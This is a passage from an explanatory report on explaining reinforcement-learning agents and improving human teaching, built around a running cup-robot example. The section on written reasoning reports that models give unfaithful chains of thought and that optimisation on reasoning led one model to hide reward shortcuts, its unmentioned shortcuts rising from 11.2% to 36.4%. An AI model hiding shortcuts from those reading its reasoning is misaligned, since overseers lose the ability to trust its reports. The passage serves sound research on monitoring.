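Oh and colleagues also selected for large gaps, so the gap can't explain the different results. The pool of candidates is a more likely explanation. Thirty models of very different sizes produce both excellent and terrible answers, and a good rule can pick them out. One model answering the same prompt several times produces a narrower range, so there is less to gain from choosing. Melikidze and colleagues also estimated quality with a separate ensemble trained on the labels, while Oh and colleagues used the model's own probabilities.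 Neither paper tests these differences separately, and Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule.

### When to pay for active choice

A rough calculation helps here. Suppose a person needs t seconds to answer a question, the software needs c seconds to choose one, and active choice needs only a fraction r of the labels. If the person has to wait while the software chooses, active choice saves time when

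r (t + c) < t

If each answer takes t = 4 seconds and active choice needs r = 1/6 of the labels, the software can spend up to 20 seconds choosing each question without losing time overall. A batch method that takes 3 seconds is well within that limit, but the 45-second wait in the robot study exceeds it. If active choice saves only a tenth of the labels, the limit drops to under half a second. When an automated judge answers almost instantly, careful choosing rarely saves time. In Oh and colleagues' setting, the active rule would have had to reach the same result in under a twentieth of the cycles to save time.

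Judging a method by the money it saves can lead to a different conclusion than judging it by the time it saves. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost roughly $25. Halving the number of labels would have saved $18, hardly enough to justify a complicated method for choosing comparisons. If each label took a doctor an hour, almost any reduction in labels would be worth the cost of the computing.

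Active choice makes most sense for a case like the cup robot, which has one owner with limited patience, a reward with few unknown weights, and a pool of mostly useless questions. Information gain is the natural rule there, or the version from Ellis and colleagues if the robot will work in several known kitchens. The case for active choice also gets stronger as the number of options grows. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove an error bound for choosing among m responses. With random pairs, the number of comparisons the bound requires grows with m(m − 1)/2. If each comparison includes a response that the current policy is likely to give, the number grows with m − 1. For 30 responses, these factors are 435 and 29, although the bound may overstate what either method needs in practice.

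When a language model generates its own candidates and automated labels are cheap, choosing comparisons at random is the better default. If the candidates come from models of very different quality, a rule that selects pairs with large gaps in quality is worth trying first.

In either case, a team can label a few hundred random pairs before committing to a selection rule. Those pairs show how much the model learns from an ordinary question, and they make a fairer test set than pairs the rule picked for being unusual. A trial with the intended trainers is also worthwhile, because people can get bored or confused by strange questions, and the main comparisons of active and random choice used answers from software.

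## Explaining the agent's behaviour to a person

When the owner picks the long route over the short one, the robot learns something about the owner. Explanations help the owner understand the robot. The owner might ask why the cup robot took a certain step, what it does in general, or when it does a particular thing. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) similarly groups more than 250 papers by whether they explain one action, one sequence of events or the whole policy.

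| Question | Method | What the cup robot's owner sees |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | Reward decomposition | +10 for arriving, −4 for steps and no entry for the laptop |
| Why this action? | Saliency map | A picture of the kitchen with the influential areas lit up |
| Why this action? | Causal explanation | A chain from the step to the reward it leads to |
| Why this action? | Counterfactual explanation | A kitchen in which the robot would have turned aside |
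| What does it do in general? | Summary of important moments | Clips of moments when the robot had most to gain or lose |
| What does it do in general? | Distilled decision tree | A flow chart that imitates the policy |
| When does it do that? | Query system | Clips that match a description, or a rule in a sentence |

### Faithfulness and usefulness

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what determined the agent's behaviour. Researchers can test this by changing the factors it identifies and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. An explanation is useful if people who have it predict the agent better, or find its faults more often, than people who don't. Whether it also helps them teach the agent better has to be tested separately.

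An explanation can have one quality without the other. Suppose the cup robot's software attaches the sentence "I kept as far from the laptop as I could" to the short route. The owner may find this reassuring, but moving the laptop would show that it is false, because the robot would still take the same path. A printout of every weight in the robot's network would be completely faithful, but the owner couldn't use it.

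Some systems learn to explain an agent's actions from examples that people have written. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that these systems' explanations can sound plausible and increase trust without any connection to how the agent decides.

### Why this action?

Reward decomposition splits the agent's expected return into its sources. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each component c of the reward, then picks the action with the highest sum:

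Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do this with a neural network that has one output branch per component, and show the values as bars. For the cup robot at the start, the bars would have these heights:

| Component | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving | +10 | +10 |
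| Steps | −4 | −6 |
| Laptop | No entry | No entry |
| Total | 6 | 4 |

The owner can see that the robot takes the short route to save two steps, and that nothing in the list concerns the laptop. An owner who isn't thinking about the laptop could still miss that omission, because a chart only has bars for the factors its designer included.

The bars can also reveal priorities that are hard to infer from the reward function. In Septon and colleagues' version of Pac-Man, an ordinary pill earned 1 point and a ghost earned at least 20. The agent still concentrated on pills because the maze held so many of them.

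Septon and colleagues consider the bars more faithful than explanations produced after training, because the agent uses the same values to choose its actions. A component's value depends on what the agent will do next, so its update during training should assume the action with the highest total value. If the update instead assumes the best action for that component alone, the bars can mislead. For example, if the reward included w = 5, the laptop bar for the first step of the short route could be 0 even if the robot goes on to pass the laptop, because turning back in time would avoid the loss.

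Saliency maps are easier to add to a finished agent. One common way to make them is to cover a small patch of the input image, run the network again, and record how much its output changes. The software repeats this across the image and highlights the patches that changed the output most.

The map shows where the influence comes from, but not how the network uses it. If the cup robot's network uses the laptop as a landmark to work out the robot's position, covering the laptop will change the network's output a lot. The owner sees a bright laptop on the map and may conclude that the robot is being careful around it.

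User studies have found little benefit from these maps alone. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), maps that highlighted objects in Pac-Man helped people predict the agent's moves no more than plain screenshots did. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues divided 124 people into four groups to study an agent in a simple strategy game. Only the group that had both saliency maps and reward bars understood the agent significantly better than the control group. This suggests the maps can help, but people may need the bars to make sense of them. Huber and colleagues (2021) added maps to video summaries and, according to Septon and colleagues, found little benefit.

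Researchers also use the maps to tell stories about what an agent has understood. According to the 2022 survey, researchers either made up most of these stories after looking at a map or had the idea earlier and used the map to judge it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) proposes a stricter test, in which the researcher treats the story as a prediction and intervenes in the game to check it. For the cup robot, that means moving the laptop and seeing whether the route changes.

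Causal explanations try to supply the missing account of what an action does. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a 2020 method by Madumal and colleagues that builds a graph of how actions affect the environment. For the cup robot, the graph might link a step forward to a shorter distance, and a shorter distance to arrival and its 10 points. To answer "why not the long route?", the software would compare the chains for the two routes and report that the long one takes two more steps for the same 10 points. The answer can only use variables in the graph, so if the graph left out the laptop, the answer would be fluent but never mention it.

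Counterfactual explanations describe what would have made the agent act differently. The cup robot would have acted differently if a box had blocked the short route, but not if the laptop had been removed. An owner who is told both facts can work out that the robot ignores the laptop.

Finding such a scene is hard when the agent sees only pictures. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, do it with an agent that already has a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will see after each action. They train a second network on the same recordings in reverse order, so that it predicts what the agent saw before each action. An explanation then takes three steps:

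1. The person names the action they expected.
2. The world model predicts the scene that this action would have led to.
3. The reverse model takes that scene and the action, and generates a picture of the scene that should have come before.

The reverse model's training does not guarantee that the policy would choose the expected action in the generated scene. A designer can check by building the scene and running the agent in it.

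Singh and colleagues tested the pictures on 70 people. The agents made coffee in a simulated world with odd recipes, some of which used lava. Once an agent was trained, the researchers removed, moved or blocked an object, and the agent failed. All participants watched a video of the failure and saw four snapshots from it. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot. To identify the cause, participants then chose one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

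| What the researchers did | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |
| Average | 65% | 27% |

The explanation group took about as long per scenario as the control group (3.55 minutes compared with 3.68) and reported less mental effort. These are large effects, but the set-up favoured the pictures. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in a single unchanging world and deliberately made it brittle. The generated pictures therefore probably looked much like the world before the change, and participants could find the answer by comparing two images. Such pictures would help an owner whose robot failed because someone moved the kettle, but the results are weaker evidence that people would understand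 an agent trained in many kitchens. The control group also had no other explanation to use.

### What does the agent do in general?

Nobody can watch everything an agent does, so a summary has to select. The best-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, runs the agent many times and gives each state an importance score:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A state scores highly if its best action has a much higher expected return, or Q-value, than its worst. The software shows the highest-scoring states as short clips, with a few steps before and after each. For Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues subtracted the second-highest Q-value, rather than the lowest, from the highest, because the game has redundant moves that the agent ignores and always rates poorly. They also skipped states that resembled ones already in the summary.

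The scores come from the agent's own values, so the summary has the same blind spots as the agent. Under the written reward, the cup robot loses 2 points for taking the long route instead of the short one, and 2 points for any step backward, so the square before the laptop is no more important than any other. If spilling the coffee lost 10 points, a summary would show the robot near the edge of the counter, where one bad step causes a spill, and the owner could watch every clip without seeing the laptop.

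Septon and colleagues tested HIGHLIGHTS and reward decomposition together, with 127 people judging simulated drivers and 159 judging Pac-Man agents. They trained the agents to have different priorities. One driver, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. Participants saw either important moments or randomly chosen ones, with or without reward bars. They then said which of two things the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent between them.

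Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both games. In Pac-Man, but not in the other game, HIGHLIGHTS improved accuracy compared with random moments. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference overall, but it may have helped with agents whose priorities were nearly equal, such as the fast driver and a Pac-Man that slightly preferred ghosts to pills. The table gives the share of correct answers for these two agents.

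| What participants saw | Fast driver | Ghost-hunting Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% | 12% |
| Important moments | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments and reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| Important moments and reward bars | 55% | 31% |

Guessing among three answers would score about 33%. People who only watched clips did worse than that for the fast driver, and no group did better than that for the ghost-hunting Pac-Man. The margins of error are also wide, such as 41% to 69% for the driver's 55%.

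The study probably overstates how much reward bars help in general. The questions were about the agent's priorities, which the bars show almost directly, and Septon and colleagues suggest that this may have left HIGHLIGHTS little to add. The groups with bars also saw still images, while the others saw videos.

Another approach is to copy the policy into a form people can read. The software runs the agent, records its states and actions, and trains a decision tree to predict the action from the state. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the table to the left?", with an action at the end of each branch. Of 34 works in Saulières's survey that fit a readable copy to an opaque policy, 17 use decision trees. A tree trained on the cup robot would not need a question about the laptop to predict the robot's actions.

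Designers usually check such a copy by how often it agrees with the original, but a high average can hide errors in the cases that matter. If the agent passes something fragile on one step in twenty, a tree could agree with the policy 95% of the time and still be wrong on every one of those steps. Like a policy copied from a person, a tree may also go wrong in states that the recorded runs never reached. Another ten works in the survey train a tree as the policy itself, which makes it faithful by definition, but a small tree may not be able to do the task well.

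### When does the agent do that?

With a summary, the software chooses what to show. ASQ-IT, the system that Amitai and colleagues built, lets the person ask. The user picks a start, an end and a condition from menus, and the system finds matching clips in a library of recorded runs. The owner of the cup robot might ask for runs that begin at the counter, end at the table and never pass the laptop. The software translates this into temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences:

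counter ∧ clear ∧ X(clear U table)

Here "clear" means the robot isn't beside the laptop, ∧ means "and", X means "from the next step" and U means "until". The software converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a recording step by step and signals when it finds a match. A forward pass finds where a matching clip ends, and a backward pass from there finds where it begins. In tests, the search took about 0.2 seconds on average.

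If no clip matches, the owner learns that the robot never avoided the laptop in the recorded runs, though it might do so in a kitchen that isn't in the library. The owner can ask only about things in the menus, which a specialist has to choose. In pilot tests, Amitai and colleagues let people type freely, but requests such as "The Frog can jump longer" were too vague for the software.

They then recruited 40 people without training in logic, excluded two who finished too quickly, and tested whether the other 38 could match queries to videos and descriptions. After about ten minutes of instruction, participants scored above the 25% expected from guessing on each of the six questions, and about 90% on four. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

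A second study tested whether ASQ-IT helps people find a fault. The researchers built a simulated car that drove normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen, then tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students watched two videos of this, proposed possible triggers, and checked their ideas with either ASQ-IT or a set of 40 HIGHLIGHTS clips. An exact answer scored 3 points, a list of ideas that included the exact trigger scored 2, and a partly correct answer scored 1. But the final answer had to be a single idea.

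| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before checking | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| People who found the exact trigger | 4 | 1 |

The HIGHLIGHTS group began with better ideas, but three of its five members then replaced the correct one with something too general. They could not call up the clips that would have settled the matter. The summary tended to show moments close to a crash, but not necessarily what triggered it. One participant said that even 100 videos wouldn't help, "because I need to refute". The scores are weak evidence because there were so few participants and one of the authors sat beside them. The inability to call up clips is still a convincing explanation for the scores, because testing an idea requires cases that could contradict it.

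Other systems answer in words. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) describes a system that answers questions such as "When do these robots rescue the victim?" The system represents every recorded state as a list of true-or-false features. It separates the states in which the robots rescued the victim from those in which they didn't, and looks for the shortest logical rule that distinguishes the two groups.

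Suppose someone retrains the cup robot with w = 5 and then asks when it takes the detour. The features are whether a laptop is beside the short route and whether the cup is full.

| Laptop beside the short route | Cup full | Takes the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No |

The first two rows differ only in whether the cup is full, so the software drops that feature and produces the answer "The robot takes the detour when a laptop is beside the short route." For a "why not" question, it searches for the features that distinguish the situation the person asked about from those in which the robot did act. In the worst case, the amount of computation grows as 3ⁿ / ln n with the number of features n, so going from 10 features to 20 multiplies it by about 45,000. Boggess and colleagues therefore filter out features unrelated to the question,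 such as a fire elsewhere in the building when someone asks about the victim.

These rules describe what occurred together in the recordings. If the laptop always stood next to a plant, the software couldn't determine which one mattered, and the rule might name the plant. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, address a related uncertainty in teams of robots that act independently. When the recordings don't show which of two tasks came first, their method's answer is that one task "may" have to precede the other. In user studies of both versions, the explanations significantly improved people's answers to questions about the robots.

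### When satisfaction and understanding part ways

Asking people whether they like an explanation is much easier than testing what they have learned from it, but the two measures often disagree. In the Pac-Man half of Septon and colleagues' study, people with reward bars were significantly more accurate than people who only watched important moments, yet both groups rated their satisfaction at about 5.4 out of 7 on average. With the drivers, satisfaction didn't differ between any of the groups.

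*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) showed people game screens altered so that the agent would act differently. Participants scored 50% of the maximum on a test of how well they understood the agents' strategies, compared with 37% in the earlier study of saliency maps. However, they were dissatisfied with the explanations and did no better at choosing the right agent for a given task.

Satisfaction rose along with performance in the coffee study and the fault-finding study. But the comparison group in the coffee study had no explanation, and the one in the fault-finding study had clips it couldn't control and found frustrating. Confidence can also mislead. One ASQ-IT user grew more confident in an answer that was only partly right after looking for clips that confirmed it. A designer should therefore measure how well people make the decision they need the explanation for, and treat ratings as a sign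 of whether people will use it.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text is appealing as an explanation because it is in plain language and covers each decision as it happens, but a model can write a sensible argument for a choice it made for another reason. Turpin and colleagues drew attention to this in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

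Researchers often test a model's written reasoning by planting a hint. Suppose a language model plans the cup robot's routes and chooses the short one in 20 of 100 kitchens. A researcher adds a note that most customers prefer short routes, and the model then chooses the short route in 60 of the same kitchens. The note must have changed at least 40 choices. If the note appears in the written reasoning for only 10 of those 60 kitchens, it changed at least 30 choices without appearing in the reasoning.

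Researchers can also interfere with the reasoning itself. If they delete a step or replace it with a false one and the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need that step. Tutek and colleagues went further in 2025 by making a model unlearn the content of individual steps. *Lie to Me* (2026) examines models whose weights are public, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) looks for differences between a model's thinking and its final answer, and *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) proposes a new intervention test. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) aims to detect unfaithful reasoning by putting the model's internal computation into words.

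Writing for the research group METR in 2025, Von Arx, Deng and colleagues argued that a model's written reasoning may be highly informative even when it fails a hint test and so counts as "unfaithful". A model that can't solve a problem without writing out the steps has to include much of its actual reasoning in the text, whereas it can follow a simple hint without writing anything.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that acted directly on a model's written reasoning. Google checked how often the model took shortcuts and how often it mentioned them. A shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task properly, as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent,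 while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, though anyone who read only its reasoning would have thought it was improving. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The shortcuts that the model did not mention in its reasoning would have risen from 11 to 46, and those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Words about shortcuts became rarer in the reasoning much faster than that, so the model may also have been writing less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

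This was one small run that wasn't part of any released model. But in a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning was the cause. The problem resembles over-optimisation of a reward model. Once training acts on the reasoning, it is no longer an independent record of what the agent is doing.

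Two other developments could make written reasoning less reliable. Cheng reports that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and a model with more control could more easily leave things out. Models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a September report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step thinking. Researchers could still test such a model by changing its surroundings and watching what it does, because this doesn't depend on anything it writes.

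## Using explanations to improve the teaching

The cup robot's reward chart lists +10 for arriving and −4 for steps, but has no entry for the laptop. An owner who notices the gap can demonstrate the long route. The software must first add a laptop feature to the reward, because a demonstration can't teach a penalty for a feature the reward doesn't include. If the software then starts with even odds on w = 0 and w = 5 and considers only the two routes, one demonstration of the long route raises the probability of w = 5 to 89%, as the owner's answer to a comparison did earlier.

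Without the chart, the owner might have demonstrated a smoother version of the short route. That would have taken about the same effort as the other demonstration, but it would have made the robot more confident in its mistake, lowering the probability to 5%.

### Asking for the missing demonstration

Since an owner can miss the gap in a chart, the robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, from May 2026, looks for the neglected feature on its own. The method assumes that people keep a feature consistent across demonstrations when they are paying attention to it. If the owner's demonstrations all keep the cup upright but pass the laptop at widely different distances, the owner probably wasn't thinking about the laptop.

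1. The software measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. It compares these variances with those of simulated demonstrators, some of whom cared about the feature and some of whom ignored it. It then picks the most probable set of neglected features. A language model can first remove features that a typical person wouldn't care about, such as the distance to a fork.
3. The robot names the neglected feature in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for demonstrations that focus on it.
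4. The software learns the reward from the old and new demonstrations together, but weights them differently.

For the last step, the choice formula gets a separate β for each feature:

P(τ) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) )

Here φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along trajectory τ, θᵢ is that feature's weight in the reward, and βᵢ is how carefully the person attended to it. In the first demonstrations, the laptop has a low β and the other features have a high one. In the new demonstrations, this is reversed.

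Suppose the owner took the long route in 10 of the first 20 demonstrations and, after the robot's question, in 19 of the next 20. Pooling them gives 29 out of 40, which implies a w of about 3. If the robot uses only the last 20 to estimate w, it gets about 4.9, close to the owner's w of 5.

In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, this method generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. In a study with people, 12 participants guided a real robot arm by hand. Normalised reward rose by 0.021 when they had heard an explanation, but fell by 0.018 when they had no guidance and by 0.016 when they had watched the robot first. The explanation condition differed from the other two by a statistically significant amount, though 0.021 is a small gain on a scale from 0 to 1.

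Nearly all of that gain depends on the reweighting. Only the demonstrations that followed an explanation received the new weights. When the software weighted all demonstrations equally, the change after explanations was −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When it applied the new weights in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The study therefore gives little evidence that explanations led people to give better demonstrations. The explanation did justify the weights, because someone without guidance could have been concentrating on any of the four features.

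After an explanation, most people reported emphasising the named feature, whereas after watching the robot they often picked the wrong one. People also became less consistent about the other features after an explanation. Their average distance from the laptop hardly changed, perhaps partly because of the explanation's wording. Some participants took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to stay far away, while others passed closer than before to demonstrate a safe working distance.

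The explanation always named the right feature by design, which probably makes the method look better than it would in a real kitchen. But the researchers also told everyone all four objectives and repeated them before each condition, so an owner who had really forgotten the laptop might benefit more from the explanation than the participants did.

People can also learn what makes a demonstration useful to a robot. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, had 20 novices practise demonstrations, half of them with a headset that displayed a corridor for the gripper's path, the right grip and a speed limit. The researchers then trained robots on new demonstrations given without this guidance. Robots taught by the guided group had an average success rate 63 percentage points higher at handling blocks. Two months later, without a refresher, the advantage was 24 points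 on an obstacle task and 39 on picking up fruit.

These are large effects for a small study, but experts designed the guidance after testing which demonstrations the robot learned from best. The guidance taught people how to move and didn't tell them what the robot had learned so far. With similar guidance, the cup robot's owner could learn to give consistent demonstrations but still demonstrate the wrong route.

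### Questions that show what the robot has learned

People also infer what a robot has learned from the preference queries it asks. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that knows where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question for the robot may show a low path that stacks the dishes and a high path that doesn't. Someone who sees this will think the robot still hasn't learned to stack.

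Habibian and colleagues assume that people expect a robot's questions to resemble what it has learned. Let z list the average and spread of each feature across the behaviours the robot currently considers best, and let μ and σ be the averages and spreads across the trajectories in question Q. Then

P(Q | z) ∝ exp( −‖(μ, σ) − z‖² )

Suppose the cup robot has learned to keep the cup upright but is unsure about the laptop. On scales from 0 to 1, its z has an average and a spread of 0.5 for closeness to the laptop, and both are 0 for tilt. Suppose a question compares a route that passes the laptop with one that avoids it, and the cup stays upright on both. This question matches z exactly and gets a relative likelihood of 1. If one of the routes also tilts the cup fully, the likelihood drops to 0.61, because the owner would take the tilt as a sign of confusion.

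The robot then asks the question with the highest value of

I + λ b(z)

where I is the information gain, b(z) is the probability that the person would assign to what the robot has really learned, and λ sets the balance. The second term isn't enough alone. A path that goes low and then high, next to one that goes high and then low, shows that the robot is unsure about height. But both have the same average height, so the answer would be worthless. As the robot learns more, I shrinks toward zero and the questions increasingly just show the person what it has learned.

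With simulated people, the robot learned as quickly using the combined rule as it did using information gain alone. The researchers then ran two studies with ten people each. In the first, participants found the combined questions easier to answer and more revealing, but saw no significant difference in the behaviour the robot finally learned.

The second study tested whether people could use what the questions revealed. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People who answered the combined questions noticed this, while those who answered purely informative ones were unsure about all three of the robot's preferences. In another task, people decided when to stop teaching. The robot was usually ready after two to four questions. People stopped after about six combined questions, but they answered all twelve informative questions that the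 experiment allowed.

People gave roughly half as many answers because they stopped sooner. The study had no group that saw only a message such as "I am now confident about height", so it's unclear whether cleverly chosen questions work better than a plain progress report.

### Telling whether the teaching worked

A person's input can also make a policy worse, so someone has to decide whether to keep the change. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested how well people do this. Over five rounds, 280 participants corrected the actions of an agent that collected coloured balls and had to avoid lava. After each round, the software proposed whichever similar pre-trained policy agreed best with the corrections. Only 65% of the proposals improved the agent's average score over 18 layouts in a control group that had to accept them all.

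The other participants watched the old and new policies side by side and chose one. Some saw the layout they had just corrected, others saw a random one, and others saw the layout on which the two policies' scores differed most. When the new policy was not an improvement overall, people who saw the layout with the largest score difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0%, which is below chance, for those who saw the layout they had corrected. The people who saw their corrected layout were better at judging improvements on that layout, and they felt more strongly that the display showed the effect of their feedback. Overall satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups.

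The cup robot's owner could be misled in the same way, because until somebody moves the laptop, a robot that avoids one particular square behaves just like one that avoids laptops.

However, Solomon and colleagues' software found the contrasting layout using the game's true score, which a robot that is still learning what its owner wants doesn't have. The robot could instead show the situation in which the two policies act most differently, but the experiment didn't test that.

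Showing people how a robot behaves in new situations may also improve their teaching. *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024) describes an earlier study in which people taught better after seeing how far a learned policy generalised. Seeing the robot start from places they had already taught, or had picked themselves, made no significant difference.

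In their own experiment, Gu and colleagues had 26 people teach a simulated robot to reach goals on a grid. After every five demonstrations, one group watched five runs of the learned policy, chosen to match its overall success rate. The researchers report better robot performance, more efficient teaching and better understanding in this group. Both groups could see the robot's success rate as a percentage, so the benefit came from seeing where the robot failed, not just from knowing how often. But the participants were university staff and students, most of whom rated their robotics experience at 4 or higher out of 7.

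### When the trainer does the explaining

If the owner says "bad" as the cup passes the laptop, the robot has to work out whether the laptop, the speed or the fruit bowl was the problem. Several methods let the trainer add a reason to the feedback.

Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ask the trainer to label an action "good" or "bad" and draw boxes around the parts of the image that matter. The software makes five copies of the image with everything outside the boxes blurred, each to a different degree. It then trains the agent on the label with both the original and the copies, using the loss

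L = L_label + 0.1 × average |Q(s, a) − Q(blurred s, a)|

For a "good" action, L_label is the gap between that action's value and the highest value. If the agent prefers a "bad" action, L_label pushes its value at least 0.05 below that of the best alternative. The second term penalises the agent when blurring changes its values. Suppose the owner boxes the cup, the table and the laptop, and in one blurred copy the value of the short route falls from 6 to 5.6 while the long route stays at 4. The average change is 0.2, which adds 0.02 to the loss, and training makes the agent less sensitive to the fruit bowl. The robot learns to avoid the laptop from the label "bad", since the boxes show only that the laptop matters.

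The agent also continues to learn from the task's reward. Guan and colleagues tried a more obvious approach too, training the agent's saliency map to match the boxes, but that agent failed to learn a usable policy on any of the five tasks.

Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, let the trainer add what would have been better. TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's signal, then gets two examples from one piece of feedback:

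L = (f − H(s, a))² + (f′ − H(s′, a′))² + max(0, cos(E, E′))

H is the predicted signal, f is −1 for what the agent did, and f′ is +1 for the alternative. E and E′ are the network's internal representations of the two cases, and the last term pushes them apart. If the owner says "turning aside would have been better", the update from the earlier TAMER example lowers the prediction for passing the laptop and also raises the one for turning aside from 0 to 0.5. The owner can instead describe a different situation, such as "Going straight on would be fine if the laptop weren't there." That should help the robot return to the short route once somebody moves the laptop, provided its state includes the laptop's position.

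For preference queries, Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, has the trainer mark the steps that decided the choice. The reward model's loss becomes

L = L_preference + 0.25 L_marks + 0.23 L_sparse

For each step, the software measures how strongly the predicted reward responds to small changes in the state and action. L_marks is a cross-entropy loss that compares these sensitivities with the trainer's marks, and L_sparse keeps the total sensitivity low. If the owner prefers the long route, that choice shows only that the short route's total predicted reward should be lower. A mark on the step beside the laptop suggests that the difference should come from that step.

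| Method | What the trainer adds | Result with simulated trainers | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Boxes around relevant objects | About 35% fewer labels on two tasks and a third fewer on another, but no clear gain on a fourth | Better scores on one driving game, with three graduate students as trainers |
| Karalus and Lindner | A better action, or a situation in which the action would be right | Faster early learning on three tasks, with no single figure for labels saved | Not tested |
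| Karalus | Marks on the decisive steps | With 700 comparisons either way, a conclusive gain on one of three simulated robots and the same final reward | Not tested |

The simulated trainers gave unusually good explanations. Karalus and Lindner's simulated trainer took its alternatives from a fully trained agent, so every counterfactual action was also an expert's correction. Extra correct examples unrelated to the current situation helped less, so the gain didn't come only from having more data. When a quarter of the feedback was random, suggesting a better action still helped, but suggesting a different situation did not. In Karalus's experiments, software made the marks by calculating which inputs influenced a trained policy, but a person might mark very different steps.

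### Wrong explanations and extra effort

The evidence from people is strongest for using explanations to judge a finished update, where the sample is also largest. The two studies of explanations meant to improve people's demonstrations had only 12 and 26 participants. None of these experiments deliberately gave people a wrong explanation of what the agent had learned, although a wrong one could do a lot of damage.

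Suppose the cup robot names height above the table as the neglected feature, when it should have named the laptop. The owner then demonstrates the right height, but the reweighting treats the first demonstrations as reliable evidence about the laptop, so the robot becomes more confident that the laptop doesn't matter. The variance test could cause this error, because an owner who always takes the short route out of habit passes the laptop at the same distance every time, which looks just like careful attention. *Robots That Know What to Ask* suggests asking first whether a named feature matters, which would prevent some wasted demonstrations but wouldn't help with a feature that the robot never names.

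Trainers can give wrong explanations too. If the owner forgets to draw a box around the table, the blurring penalty trains the robot to ignore where the table is, which a plain "good" or "bad" would not do.

Explanations also take effort, and few of these experiments measured how much. Hearing the robot's explanation had no significant effect on the workload of the 12 people who guided the arm. Five of them preferred explanations, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. Gu and colleagues cite other research in which people relied too much on a robot's explanations or the extra mental load cancelled out the benefit.

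The best figures on trainers' time come from the driving game. In 30 minutes, trainers gave an average of 2,405 labels without boxes and 2,026 with them, so a label with boxes took about 19% longer. If people saved 30% to 35% of the labels, as the simulated trainers did, their total teaching time would fall by only 17% to 23%. Even that saving depends on software that detects objects and tracks them from frame to frame, which meant trainers mostly just removed the boxes they didn't want. Marking steps in a pair of clips could easily double the time per comparison, and it would then have to halve the number of comparisons to keep the total time the same.

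## Combining the methods and testing the result

The cup robot's owner can combine different kinds of input. One demonstration shows the robot how to get an upright cup to the table, which it might otherwise take a very long time to discover by chance. A demonstration of the long route shows only that w, the penalty for a step beside the laptop, is above 2, but a few comparisons can then narrow it down. If the robot spills only when someone has left a chair in the way, the owner probably won't think to demonstrate that case, but can take over when it happens.

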